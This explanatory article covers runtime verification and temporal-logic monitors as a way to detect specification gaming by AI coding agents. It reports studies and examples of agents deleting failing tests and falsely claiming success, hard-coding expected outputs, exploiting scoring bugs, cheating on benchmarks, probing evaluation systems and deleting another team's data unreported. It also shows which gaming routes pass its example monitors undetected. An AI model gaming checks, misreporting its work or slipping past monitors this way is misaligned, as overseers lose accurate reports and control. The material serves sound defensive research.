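# Runtime verification and contracts as monitors for specification gaming

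## What are specification gaming and runtime verification?

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system satisfies the stated metric for a task but violates the intent behind it. The metric is what the system is scored on, such as points in a game or tests passed by a program. The intent is what the person who set the task wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. Many researchers call this reward hacking, though some reserve that term for exploits that a system learns during training.

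Runtime verification is an older computer science technique that checks a running program against formal rules, step by step, and reports any violations. The name dates from a 2001 workshop, and some of the early tools came out of NASA's Ames Research Center, where Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu wanted better checks on software for spacecraft and rovers. The rules can take the form of contracts, which state what each component of a system must do and what it may assume about the rest. These methods offer a way to detect gaming by an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a command line) from the record of its actions.

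### The metric and the intent

The best-known example of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent to play it in 2016. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race and assumed the score was a good enough stand-in for that goal. The agent found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race but still outscored human players.

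Coding agents do something similar in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one session, the agent had to update a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. When one test kept failing, the agent deleted it, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and told the user that it had converted the integration tests. The code compiled and passed its automatic style checks, so the job would have looked finished to anyone who checked only those results. Zhang found severe overstatements of success like this one in about 2% of sessions.

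Agents may game a specification even when they understand what people want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models exploited bugs in scoring code. When asked, the models showed that they knew users would not want this and disavowed such strategies. Spelling out the intent does not reliably help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR figures in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% under the original prompt and 95% under a prompt asking for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended.

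Researchers draw the boundary of specification gaming in slightly different places. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation function and the developers or users did not intend it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts as cheating any shortcut to the goal that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its explicit rules. AISI's definition is broader in that it includes failed attempts, but narrower in that it leaves out exploits that nobody thought to prohibit.

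### How often agents do it

The newest public figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates at the high end of the tracker, including 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

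The scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant was run only five times, so the margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The exact order of the leading models therefore means little, but margins of that size are too small to account for the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. One of the failures that Faisal describes involved a shared build cache, a store of files that saves programmers from compiling the same code twice. The agent had to free up space, so it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

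AISI looked at cheating in cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters, the flag, by breaking into a simulated system within set limits. Every model tried to cheat some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. More capable models did not cheat noticeably more or less than weaker ones. AISI takes this as a sign that the details of training matter a good deal. In one test, which staff had misconfigured so that it had no solution, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

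The May 2026 study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues covers eight environments, five of which do not involve code. Most of the models it tested date from 2025, so its design is now more interesting than the levels of gaming it measured. In the sales environment, the agent logs confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, so it can meet the quota only by logging invalid ones. In the data-entry environment, one of the files that should contain a task is empty, and the agent can see that the scoring script checks little more than the format of each answer. The agent games this environment if it invents an answer without mentioning that the task is missing.

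The coding environments use programming problems in which one unit test expects a wrong output, so a correct solution fails that test. The model gets three attempts and sees the expected and actual outputs after each. By default, it may quit instead of submitting. A run counts as gaming if the submission passes every test, including the incorrect one.

All the frontier models gamed at least some of the time in most of the environments. The study also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good outcomes. In every pair, the later model gamed more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding environments and 43% in the others. Training on checkable coding problems may be teaching models to satisfy the check, but the experiment cannot separate this from a general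 change in how the models reason.

Published cheating rates differ partly because audits count cheating differently. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode's audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models, found that 37.1% of passes on a cybersecurity benchmark under the ordinary prompt involved cheating. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards institute, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a similar benchmark. The first figure is a share of passes and the second a share of all logs, and the audits also covered different models and used different methods. In Kouremetis's audit, prohibitions in the prompt cut the propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure.

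Someone or something has to decide whether each run counts as specification gaming. AISI used a language model to label its runs, checked that model against examples found by hand, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. Asking the agents was not an adequate substitute, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Efroni (2026) argues in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants known exploits in command-line tasks so that a program can recognise their use automatically. For tasks without planted exploits, a program needs some other statement of what to look for.

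### Checking a run against rules

Runtime verification supplies that statement as a formal rule about what happens during a run. An event is one recorded step of the run, such as a command, a change to a file or a message. A trace is the ordered sequence of events. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on an event and the recorded state, such as whether the event writes to a file in the test folder. A rule is built from predicates, and a trace either satisfies or violates it. A monitor is a program that reads the trace event by event and, after each one, outputs a verdict of satisfied, violated or undecided.

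"Specification" means a set of rules in runtime verification, but in specification gaming it means the stated objective that the agent exploits, which here is the metric.

A textbook example comes from the programming language Java. A program that goes through a list should check whether another item exists before taking one. The events are calls to two methods, `hasNext` and `next`, and the monitor needs only three states: another item exists, no item remains, or it is unknown whether one remains. When `hasNext` returns true, the monitor enters the first state. A call to `next` is safe in that state and moves the monitor to the unknown state. A call to `next` in the second or third state violates the rule. Engineers usually write such rules in a temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "until", and software can then generate the monitor.

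To use a monitor, engineers must also instrument the program, which means adding code that reports each relevant event. The monitor can then run alongside the program and may be able to interrupt it, or it can read the logs afterwards.

A tester picks some inputs, runs the program and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so the result covers only those inputs. Model checking explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach, so it can prove in advance that a property holds for all executions, or else produce a counterexample. Runtime verification covers only the executions it observes, but these come from the actual system, so nobody has to build a faithful model first.

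This trade-off is fairly easy to accept when the system being checked is an AI agent. Nobody has a model of a frontier language model that is both accurate and small enough to explore exhaustively, but a log of the agent's commands often already exists. Testing can also miss gaming in coding work, because the tests are often the metric, and an agent that has gamed them will pass them.

### Three sets of traces

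A coding agent might be asked to fix a date function that rejects 29 February in leap years, which causes one of the project's tests to fail. The agent can read and edit files and run commands and tests. Its submission scores one if all the tests pass and zero otherwise. The intended result is a date function that works, with the rest of the program intact. Real benchmarks are similar. In SWE-bench Verified, as NIST describes it, agents must fix past issues in open-source libraries, and because those libraries have since been updated, an agent with internet access can look up the corrected code.

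Now collect every trace that the agent could produce. Some of them satisfy the metric; call that set M. Some satisfy the intent, and these form the set I. The traces that satisfy the rules form a third set, R. Writing A \ B for the members of A that are not in B, and ∩ for the overlap of two sets, the definitions are short:

- gaming = M \ I
- miss = (M \ I) ∩ R
- false alarm = I \ R

A miss is gaming that the monitor passes, and a false alarm is acceptable behaviour that it flags. Suppose the only rule is that the agent never changes anything in the test folder.

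| What the agent does | Metric | Intent | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the date function | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | good work, no flag |
| Deletes the failing test | satisfied | violated | violated | gaming, caught |
| Adds a special case for the one date in the test | satisfied | violated | satisfied | miss |
| Repairs the function and corrects a faulty test | satisfied | satisfied | violated | false alarm |
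| Repairs the function and leaves a faulty test failing | violated | satisfied | satisfied | good work, zero score |
| Edits the tests, but they still fail | violated | violated | violated | failed attempt, caught |

The fifth row describes the coding problems that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, where a solution cannot both be good work and get a full score. The last row is not gaming under the definition used here, because the metric is still not satisfied, but AISI would count it as cheating if the task put the tests off limits.

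Adding a rule can only shrink R, so misses stay the same or fall, and false alarms stay the same or rise. A second rule against writing specific dates into the function would catch the special case in the third row, but it would also flag an honest programmer who needed to record the day a country changed its calendar. A monitor with no misses and no false alarms would need rules that agree with the intent on every trace that passes the tests. Nobody has the intent in a form a program can evaluate; if they did, they could score the agent on it directly.

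Defining the sets over single traces is also a simplification, because one trace may not be enough to show whether the agent met the intent. In another of the eight environments, a customer-service agent withholds its rating link from angry customers, but in any one conversation it may seem to have just forgotten the link.

Rules written by people are therefore a second approximation of the intent, added to the metric. They can be useful without matching I everywhere, as long as they exclude the parts of M \ I that agents actually reach. But if a developer makes compliance with the rules part of the score, the metric becomes M ∩ R, and the gaming that remains possible is exactly the set of misses.

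## How does a temporal rule become a monitor?

Someone who wants to monitor an agent usually starts with a sentence about the order of events, such as "the agent never edits a test file". They have to restate that sentence in a temporal logic before software can generate a monitor from it. The most common is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs.

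### Writing rules in LTL

An LTL formula combines predicates with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if, then") and temporal operators, which refer to other positions in the trace. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and i is the position of the current event.

| Formula | Read as | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at i + 1 |
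| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some k ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i to k − 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some k ≥ i |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every k ≥ i |
| φ S ψ | φ since ψ | ψ is true at some k ≤ i, and φ is true at every position from k + 1 to i |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first event. F φ is an abbreviation for true U φ, and G φ is an abbreviation for ¬F ¬φ. Standard LTL has no past operators, but monitoring tools often add "since" because many practical rules concern what happened before some event.

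For the coding agent with the leap-year bug, four predicates are enough to begin with. `edit` is true of an event that changes any file, and `edit_test` of one that changes a test file. `pass` is true of a test run in which every test passes, and `claim` of a message in which the agent reports success. They give two rules:

- The test-file rule is `G ¬edit_test`: the agent never edits a test file.
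- The claim rule is `G (claim → (¬edit S pass))`: the agent claims success only if no file has changed since the last passing test run.

Real projects have rules much like the second one. *ActPlane* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing rules on agents through the operating system, includes a rule that stops the agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. A rule that required only some earlier passing run would be much weaker, since the agent could pass the tests, rewrite the function and then commit.

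If a flaky test passes and then fails on a second run with no edit in between, the claim rule still allows the claim. Replacing `¬edit` with `¬(edit ∨ fail)` would block the claim in this case.

When several agents work in parallel, the order of events can be unclear. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) describes a workflow in which one agent runs the tests and another decides whether to merge the code. The second agent receives a passing result and decides to merge while a later failure report is still in transit. A monitor that sorted the log by sending time would block the merge, even though the second agent had not yet received the failure report when it decided.

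### Verdicts on an unfinished run

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor only ever has a finite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, bridge the gap by considering every way the trace could continue. Given a finite trace u and a rule φ, the verdict is:

- satisfied (true), if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- violated (false), if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
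- undecided, in all other cases.

A finite trace with the verdict "violated" is a bad prefix, because nothing the agent does next can make it satisfy the rule. A good prefix is a finite trace that satisfies the rule whatever the agent does next.

Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading, and give an example from C++. A program sets up certain shared objects before its main function starts, in an order that the language leaves undefined. If it launches a parallel thread too early, the locks the thread needs may not exist yet. The rule is `¬spawn U init`, or "no new thread until initialisation is complete". It is permanently violated if a thread starts first, and permanently satisfied if initialisation finishes first. Before either event, both outcomes are possible, but a two-verdict monitor would still have to report one of them.

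Without a model of the system, a monitor can never report the test-file rule as satisfied during the run, since the agent could always edit a test next. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system that produces either an error or a harmless signal, and after that nothing else of interest. A monitor with a model of that system can report "no error ever occurs" as satisfied as soon as it reads the harmless signal. Likewise, if the agent's sandbox permanently locked the test folder halfway through the task, a monitor that took the lock into account could report the test-file rule as satisfied at that point, provided the agent had not already edited a test.

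In general, a monitor cannot work out the verdict on a compound formula from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first event, "the tests eventually pass" and "the tests never pass" are both undecided, yet the formula that joins them with "or" is already satisfied because it is a tautology. The formula "the tests eventually pass or the agent eventually claims success" also has two undecided parts at that point, but it is undecided as a whole.

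In *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) showed that the three-valued logic can be defined piece by piece, although Bauer and colleagues had concluded that it could not. The 2024 definition gives each part of a formula two sets of traces, those that settle it as true and those that settle it as false, instead of a single verdict. A monitor still needs a practical way to take all the continuations into account.

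### Judging a completed run

Agent runs end, and a finished run has no continuations to consider. LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces, has the same grammar but evaluates formulas on the completed trace, so every rule is either true or false. "Eventually" means at or before the last event, and "always" means up to and including it. "Next φ" is false at the last event because no event follows it.

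Some formulas have a different meaning on a finite trace. On an infinite trace, `G F pass` requires the tests to pass infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that, on a finite trace, a formula of this form requires only that the condition after `G F` be true at the last event. The coding agent's last event would have to be a passing test run, so an agent that passed the tests and then reported its success would violate the rule. `F G pass` reduces to the same requirement. A conditional rule such as `G (edit → F pass)`, which requires a passing run after every edit, is still useful on a finite trace.

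That conditional rule also shows why a monitor may need more than three verdicts. After an edit with no passing run yet, the verdict is undecided, but the agent would be in breach if it stopped there. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) translates LTLf rules about an agent's tool calls into automata and splits "undecided" into two verdicts, according to whether the trace so far would satisfy the rule if the agent stopped now. The system blocks an action only when the violation is permanent, and checks any open obligation at the end. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) similarly waits until the agent's run is complete to evaluate rules that can't be decided from a partial run.

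### Building the automaton

Bauer and colleagues give a construction that turns an LTL formula into a finite-state machine with a verdict for each state. The construction has six steps, and the test-file rule is simple enough to follow through all of them.

1. Take the rule and its negation. The negation of `G ¬edit_test` is `F edit_test`, "the agent eventually edits a test file".
2. Translate each formula into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if some path through the machine visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here, both automata have the states "clean" and "dirty". They start in "clean", move to "dirty" at the first test edit and stay there. For the rule, "clean" is the accepting state; for the negation, it is "dirty".
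3. Remove every state from which the automaton accepts nothing. The automaton for the rule loses "dirty", since no continuation from there satisfies the rule. The automaton for the negation keeps both states, because a test edit can still follow "clean".
4. Treat all the remaining states as accepting and let the automata read finite traces. The automaton for the rule now accepts exactly those traces that could still end up satisfying it, and the automaton for the negation accepts those that could still end up violating it.
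5. Determinise both automata, so that each event leads to exactly one next state. The standard method replaces single states with sets of states. In this example, there is nothing to do.
6. Run the two automata side by side as one machine, the product, and give each pair of states a verdict. If the automaton for the rule has rejected the trace, the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for the negation has rejected it, the verdict is "satisfied". If neither has, it is "undecided". Then merge any states that behave identically.

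The finished monitor for the test-file rule has two states. It starts as undecided and moves to violated at the first test edit. For the C++ rule, the product has four states, which merging reduces to three, one for each verdict. Because the construction accounts for all possible continuations, the monitor reports a violation or a satisfaction at the earliest event that settles it.

The construction accepts only future operators, so the claim rule must also be rewritten to use only those. Let `wait` stand for "no claim before a passing test run", which holds even if no run ever passes, provided the agent never makes a claim. If each event is only one of an edit, a test run or a claim, the claim rule is equivalent to `wait ∧ G (edit → wait)`. This means the agent must wait for a passing run before making a claim, both at the start and after every edit.

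Its monitor has three states:

| State | On an edit | On a passing run | On a claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale (start) | stale | fresh | violated | undecided |
| Fresh | stale | fresh | fresh | undecided |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

A failing test run leaves the state unchanged.

For a formula of size n, the number of monitor states can be on the order of 2^(2^n) in the worst case, because step 2 can produce a number of states exponential in n and step 5 can make that number exponential again. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi proved that some formulas require doubly exponential monitors, so no construction can avoid this in general.

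Rules that people write in practice tend to be much easier to turn into monitors. Bauer and colleagues tried their construction on 97 LTL formulas from a public collection of specifications. For all but the 43 formulas that no finite trace can settle, the monitors had about as many states as the formulas had symbols, and each was smaller than the two Büchi automata it was built from. The collection predates AI agents, but both rules in the running example fit its common patterns. For larger formulas, the software can skip the full determinisation and store only the set of states that the trace so far could have reached. This avoids the second exponential increase but requires more work per event.

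### Rewriting the rule after each event

Formula progression does without the automaton. After each event, the monitor replaces the rule with a new formula that describes what the rest of the trace must satisfy. A predicate becomes true or false, depending on the event. X φ becomes φ. Writing φ′ and ψ′ for the rewritten versions of φ and ψ, the other important cases are:

- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ))
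- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ.

When the agent edits the source code, `G ¬edit_test` becomes `true ∧ G ¬edit_test`, which simplifies to the original rule. When it edits a test file, the rule becomes `false ∧ G ¬edit_test`, which is false, so the monitor reports a violation.

The claim rule starts as `wait ∧ G (edit → wait)`. An edit or a failing test run leaves it unchanged. A passing run satisfies `wait`, leaving only `G (edit → wait)`. A claim at this point changes nothing, but another edit brings `wait` back. A claim made while `wait` is outstanding makes the whole formula false. Progression therefore moves between three formulas, which correspond to the three states in the table, but the monitor computes the formulas as it needs them.

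This method depends on simplification. If the rule is `F pass` and the tests pass, the rewriting produces `true ∨ F pass`, which the monitor must reduce to `true`. Some formulas are harder to simplify. For example, `X pass ∨ X ¬pass` is true of any infinite trace, but a simplifier that looks only at the current event will not reduce it to `true` until one event later. Amjad and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that progression produces exactly the three-valued verdicts, provided that the monitor recognises every formula that is always true or always false. A full check for such formulas can require the automata that progression was meant to avoid.

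Without simplification, the formula can grow exponentially as the run goes on. Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, in *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, limit this growth by converting the formula to a standard form after every event. For a rule of size n, the stored formula then never exceeds a size on the order of n · 2^n, however long the run is. When the run ends, their tool reaches a verdict by counting any outstanding "always" as true and any outstanding "eventually" as false. They used it to test a NASA planetary rover's control software, about 35,000 lines of C++. The first run exposed a previously unknown error in which one task failed to recognise that another had ended too early.

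Rules about the past take even less memory to monitor. `¬edit S pass` is true now if the tests pass now, or if there is no edit now and the formula was true at the previous event. The monitor has to remember only the formula's previous value, however long the history. Havelund and Roşu's *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* uses this fact to generate monitors that store two bits for each part of the formula, one for the current event and one for the previous event. With its outer "always" removed, the claim rule has six parts and needs twelve bits.

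Past operators also help when building an automaton. De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, found that formulas with only past operators can express everything LTLf can, and that building the automaton takes exponentially less computation in the worst case. Translating an existing formula from one form to the other takes a lot of computation, though, so the saving mainly benefits people who write their rules with past operators from the start.

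### Two traces from the leap-year task

In trace A, the agent edits the date function, but the tests still fail. It then edits the failing test, runs the tests again, sees them pass and claims success.

| Event in trace A | Test-file rule | ¬edit S pass | Claim rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edits the date function | undecided | false | undecided |
| 2. Runs the tests, which fail | undecided | false | undecided |
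| 3. Edits the failing test | **violated** | false | undecided |
| 4. Runs the tests, which pass | violated | true | undecided |
| 5. Claims success | violated | true | undecided |
| End of run | violated | | satisfied |

The monitor flags the gaming at the third event, before the agent has gained anything from it. The claim rule does not flag it, because the agent did run the tests after its last edit and they passed. That rule would flag a different shortcut, in which the agent makes another change after the passing run and reports success without testing it.

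In trace B, the agent leaves the tests unchanged and writes the expected outputs directly into the date function, which then returns the right answers for the tested dates but remains broken for others.

| Event in trace B | Test-file rule | ¬edit S pass | Claim rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hard-codes the expected outputs | undecided | false | undecided |
| 2. Runs the tests, which pass | undecided | true | undecided |
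| 3. Claims success | undecided | true | undecided |
| End of run | satisfied | | satisfied |

Trace B is specification gaming even though it satisfies the metric and both rules. Adding more temporal operators would not help, because an honest agent that repaired the function, ran the tests and claimed success would produce the same sequence of predicate values (an edit, a passing run and a claim). Any rule that uses only these four predicates and flags trace B would therefore also flag the honest agent's run.

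A true report of passing tests can also accompany broken code without any intent to game. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared coding agents with and without a file of written rules and scored their work using hidden tests. With the file present, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported in 11 of 36 steps that the task was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The tests it had added itself did pass. The likely cause was a conflict between two instructions in the file, one to add a safeguard against duplicate requests and one to do exactly what the task asked. The claim rule cannot distinguish this case from trace B or from good work, because the relevant difference is in what the code does.

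### Adding data values and distances

To distinguish trace B from an honest repair, the monitor has to check the contents of the edit. First-order temporal logic makes this possible by adding the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", and variables that range over data in the trace, such as file names, amounts or test outputs. One possible rule is that, for every value v that the tests expect as an output, the agent never writes v into the source code as a constant. This would flag the crudest version of trace B, but it would raise false alarms, as a ban on specific dates would, and an agent could evade it by writing 30 + 30 instead of 60.

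Data values are more obviously useful when a rule connects two events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) considers the rule that an agent may take an irreversible action on an object only after someone has approved that action on that object. Ordinary LTL would need a separate predicate for each object, and nobody can list the objects in advance. If the rule required only some earlier approval, approval to delete one record would also allow the agent to delete another. The paper's logic also includes time limits, so a rule can require approval within the past 24 hours.

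Elkoussy and Perez use data values to check whether an agent looked up its answer. They describe two runs in which an agent gives the same correct answer to a question about a codebase. The agent searches and reads the relevant files first in one run and answers from memory in the other. Their rule requires every name in the answer to appear in some tool's output, so the run from memory violates it. The checker collects the names from the trace, substitutes each into the formula and evaluates the resulting formulas one by one.

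Arithmetic on data values complicates monitoring further. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) extends LTLf with comparisons between numbers at different events, which makes monitoring undecidable in general, so no algorithm can give the correct verdict for every rule. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by restricting each comparison to the current event and a few stored quantities, such as the number of calls so far. Each comparison is then another true-or-false predicate, and the automaton construction works as before.

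Some rules concern rates and amounts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that past-time LTL can require an alarm within a fixed number of steps but has no natural way to limit the rate of false positives over a rolling window, because its operators do not add up numbers.

Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, applies temporal operators to measured quantities that change over time. In its quantitative form, the verdict is a number that is positive if the trace satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it, and the number's size is the margin. For the rule that a quantity x always stays below a limit c, the verdict is the smallest value of c − x during the run. For the rule that x eventually falls below c, it is the largest value. If an agent must use less than 60 minutes of computing time and has used 58, its margin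 is two minutes, so a supervisor can step in before it breaks the rule. The test-file rule has no such margin unless someone decides how to measure one. It treats deleting a blank line from a test the same as deleting the test's only check, because both are edits.

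## Which rules can be decided from a finite run?

While an agent is still running, a monitor for the rule "never edit a test file" can report that the rule has been broken, but not that it has been satisfied. For "the tests eventually pass", a monitor can only report that the rule has been satisfied. For some rules it can report neither, however long the run lasts.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

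A good prefix permanently satisfies a rule, and a bad prefix permanently violates it. A prefix is ugly if no finite extension of it is good or bad, so the verdict stays undecided whatever the agent does next.

The rule `¬claim U pass` requires the tests to pass at some point and forbids any claim of success before then. After three edits the verdict is undecided, but the trace is not ugly, because a passing run would make it good and a claim would make it bad. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) gives an example with ugly prefixes: "a happens first, and after that b happens infinitely often". A trace that starts with anything other than `a` is bad, and every trace that starts with `a` is ugly.

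Two important classes of rules follow from these definitions:

- A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix.
- A rule is a co-safety property if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix.

The test-file rule, `G ¬edit_test`, is a safety property because the first test edit completes a bad prefix. The claim rule is also a safety property, because nothing the agent does later can undo a claim made after an untested edit. `F pass`, "the tests eventually pass", is a co-safety property. The negation of a safety property is always a co-safety property, because a bad prefix for a rule is a good prefix for its negation.

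A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, meaning that every finite trace has a finite extension that is good or bad. The definition goes back to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, but Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that Pnueli and Zaks defined it only for a rule paired with a particular trace. Later writers had to choose whether to require such an extension for every finite trace or for at least one, and most required it for every trace.

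Every safety property is monitorable because any finite trace u either settles the verdict or can be extended to a trace that does. If every continuation of u satisfies the rule, u is a good prefix. Otherwise, some infinite continuation violates the rule, and by the definition of safety that continuation has a bad prefix x. If x is longer than u, x extends u and settles the verdict. If not, u begins with x, so u is also a bad prefix. The same proof works for co-safety properties if "good" is swapped with "bad" and "satisfies" with "violates".

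### Promises with no time limit

The rule `G F pass` requires the tests to pass infinitely often. Any finite trace u can still end up satisfying the rule, if only passing test runs follow, or violating it, if only failing runs follow, so u is neither good nor bad. The same is true of every finite extension of u, so every finite trace is ugly. The monitor for this rule has a single state and always returns "undecided".

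*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses the same kind of argument for "every request is eventually answered". The coding agent's equivalent is the repair rule `G (fail → F pass)`, which requires every failing test run to be followed eventually by a passing one. Any finite run could still satisfy the rule if all later test runs pass, or violate it if they all fail. An agent can therefore keep postponing a repair without ever producing a bad prefix.

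"The fix keeps working" is harder to classify because it has two readings. If it means that the function never fails after the agent delivers it, then it is a safety property. One failure proves a violation, but no finite run can confirm the fix. If it means that the function may fail any number of times but eventually works permanently, the formula is `F G works`. Bollig lists formulas of this form as unmonitorable. No failure proves a violation, because any failure could be the last.

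A monitorable rule can also miss gaming on an endless run, because monitorability means only that a verdict remains possible, and the agent may never do what would trigger one. In CoastRunners, the obvious rule is `F finish`, "the boat eventually finishes the race", which is a co-safety property. The boat that circled the lagoon never finished, but it could still have headed for the finish line at any moment. Without a time limit, the monitor would therefore have reported "undecided" for as long as the boat kept scoring.

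### What a monitor can guarantee

Aceto and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a ranking of rules by what their monitors can guarantee. The table lists their five levels, each with an example rule that reaches that level but no higher.

| Level | What the monitor guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | it never gives a wrong verdict | every failure is eventually repaired |
| Informative | it reaches a verdict on at least one trace | the agent gets approval before its first edit, or it reports to the user infinitely often |
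| Persistently informative | a verdict is still possible after every finite trace | the agent never edits a test, and the tests eventually pass |
| Partially complete | it catches every violation, or it recognises every satisfaction | the agent never edits a test |
| Complete | it does both | the tests pass within the first 20 events |

In the second row, early approval permanently satisfies the rule, but if the agent edits first, the verdict depends on the reports and stays undecided. The third level is monitorability in the usual strict sense. The example in the last row assumes that the run continues for at least 20 events. If a run may stop at any time, as Aceto and colleagues assume, only trivial rules are complete, because the monitor would have to give an irrevocable verdict before the first event.

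Amjad and colleagues work out a similar hierarchy for infinite traces and have checked all their proofs by computer. For these traces, the complete rules are exactly those that are both safety and co-safety properties. The hierarchy also shows a risk in joining rules. One example is the pair "the second event is a test run, or the tests pass infinitely often" and "the second event is not a test run, or the tests pass infinitely often". The second event of any trace permanently satisfies one of these rules. But joining them with "and" gives "the tests pass infinitely often", which never receives a verdict. It is safer to monitor such rules separately.

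The strict version does not have this problem. Bauer shows that joining monitorable rules with "and" or "or", or negating them, always gives another monitorable rule. But a rule can be monitorable for an unhelpful reason. If the test-file rule and the repair rule are joined with "and", the result is monitorable because after any finite trace the agent could edit a test, which would violate it. The monitor still gives no information about repairs. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015), in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, show that in general, adding a single forbidden event to any rule makes it monitorable, even if the monitor only waits for that event.

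### Testing a rule in advance

The simplest way to test whether a rule is monitorable is to build its monitor and look for a trap, an undecided state from which no path leads to "satisfied" or "violated". The search is fast, but the monitor's size can be doubly exponential in the size of the rule's formula.

Bauer tried to avoid building it. His algorithm guesses a path, one step at a time, to a point where no finite continuation can refute either the rule or its negation. At each candidate point, it tests for liveness, meaning that no finite trace can violate a formula. Bauer relied on an earlier result that this test needs only polynomial memory, and concluded that deciding monitorability is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be done in polynomial memory and is as hard as any problem that can.

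Bauer's upper bound is no longer established for LTL formulas, because Diekert and colleagues give the liveness test as EXPSPACE-complete, which means it can need exponential memory. His lower bound still holds, so deciding whether an LTL formula is monitorable is known only to lie between PSPACE and EXPSPACE. Bollig's 2026 notes still give the same gap. When engineers write rules directly as automata, the problem is PSPACE-complete for Büchi automata in general and takes only polynomial time for deterministic ones.

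These are worst cases, and rules for agents tend to be short enough that building the monitor and searching it for traps is practical. But the lower bound suggests that no quick check of a formula's syntax can always give the right answer.

### Monitoring part of a rule

Many tools reject rules that are not monitorable. In *Towards Partial Monitoring*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) argue that this discards useful checks. They keep the standard monitor and relabel each trap with a fourth verdict, "give up", so that the system can switch the monitor off once it has become useless.

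One example is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. Radiation must stay low until the rover takes a high or medium reading. After a high reading, the rover must eventually go to be decontaminated. After a medium reading, it must keep inspecting the storage tanks forever. The whole rule is not monitorable because the medium branch contains an "infinitely often" requirement. The monitor can still confirm that the rover went to decontamination after a high reading, and it can report a violation if the rover does something else while radiation is low. A verdict becomes impossible only after a medium reading. For the simpler rule that the rover inspects tank 1 infinitely often, a verdict is impossible from the start.

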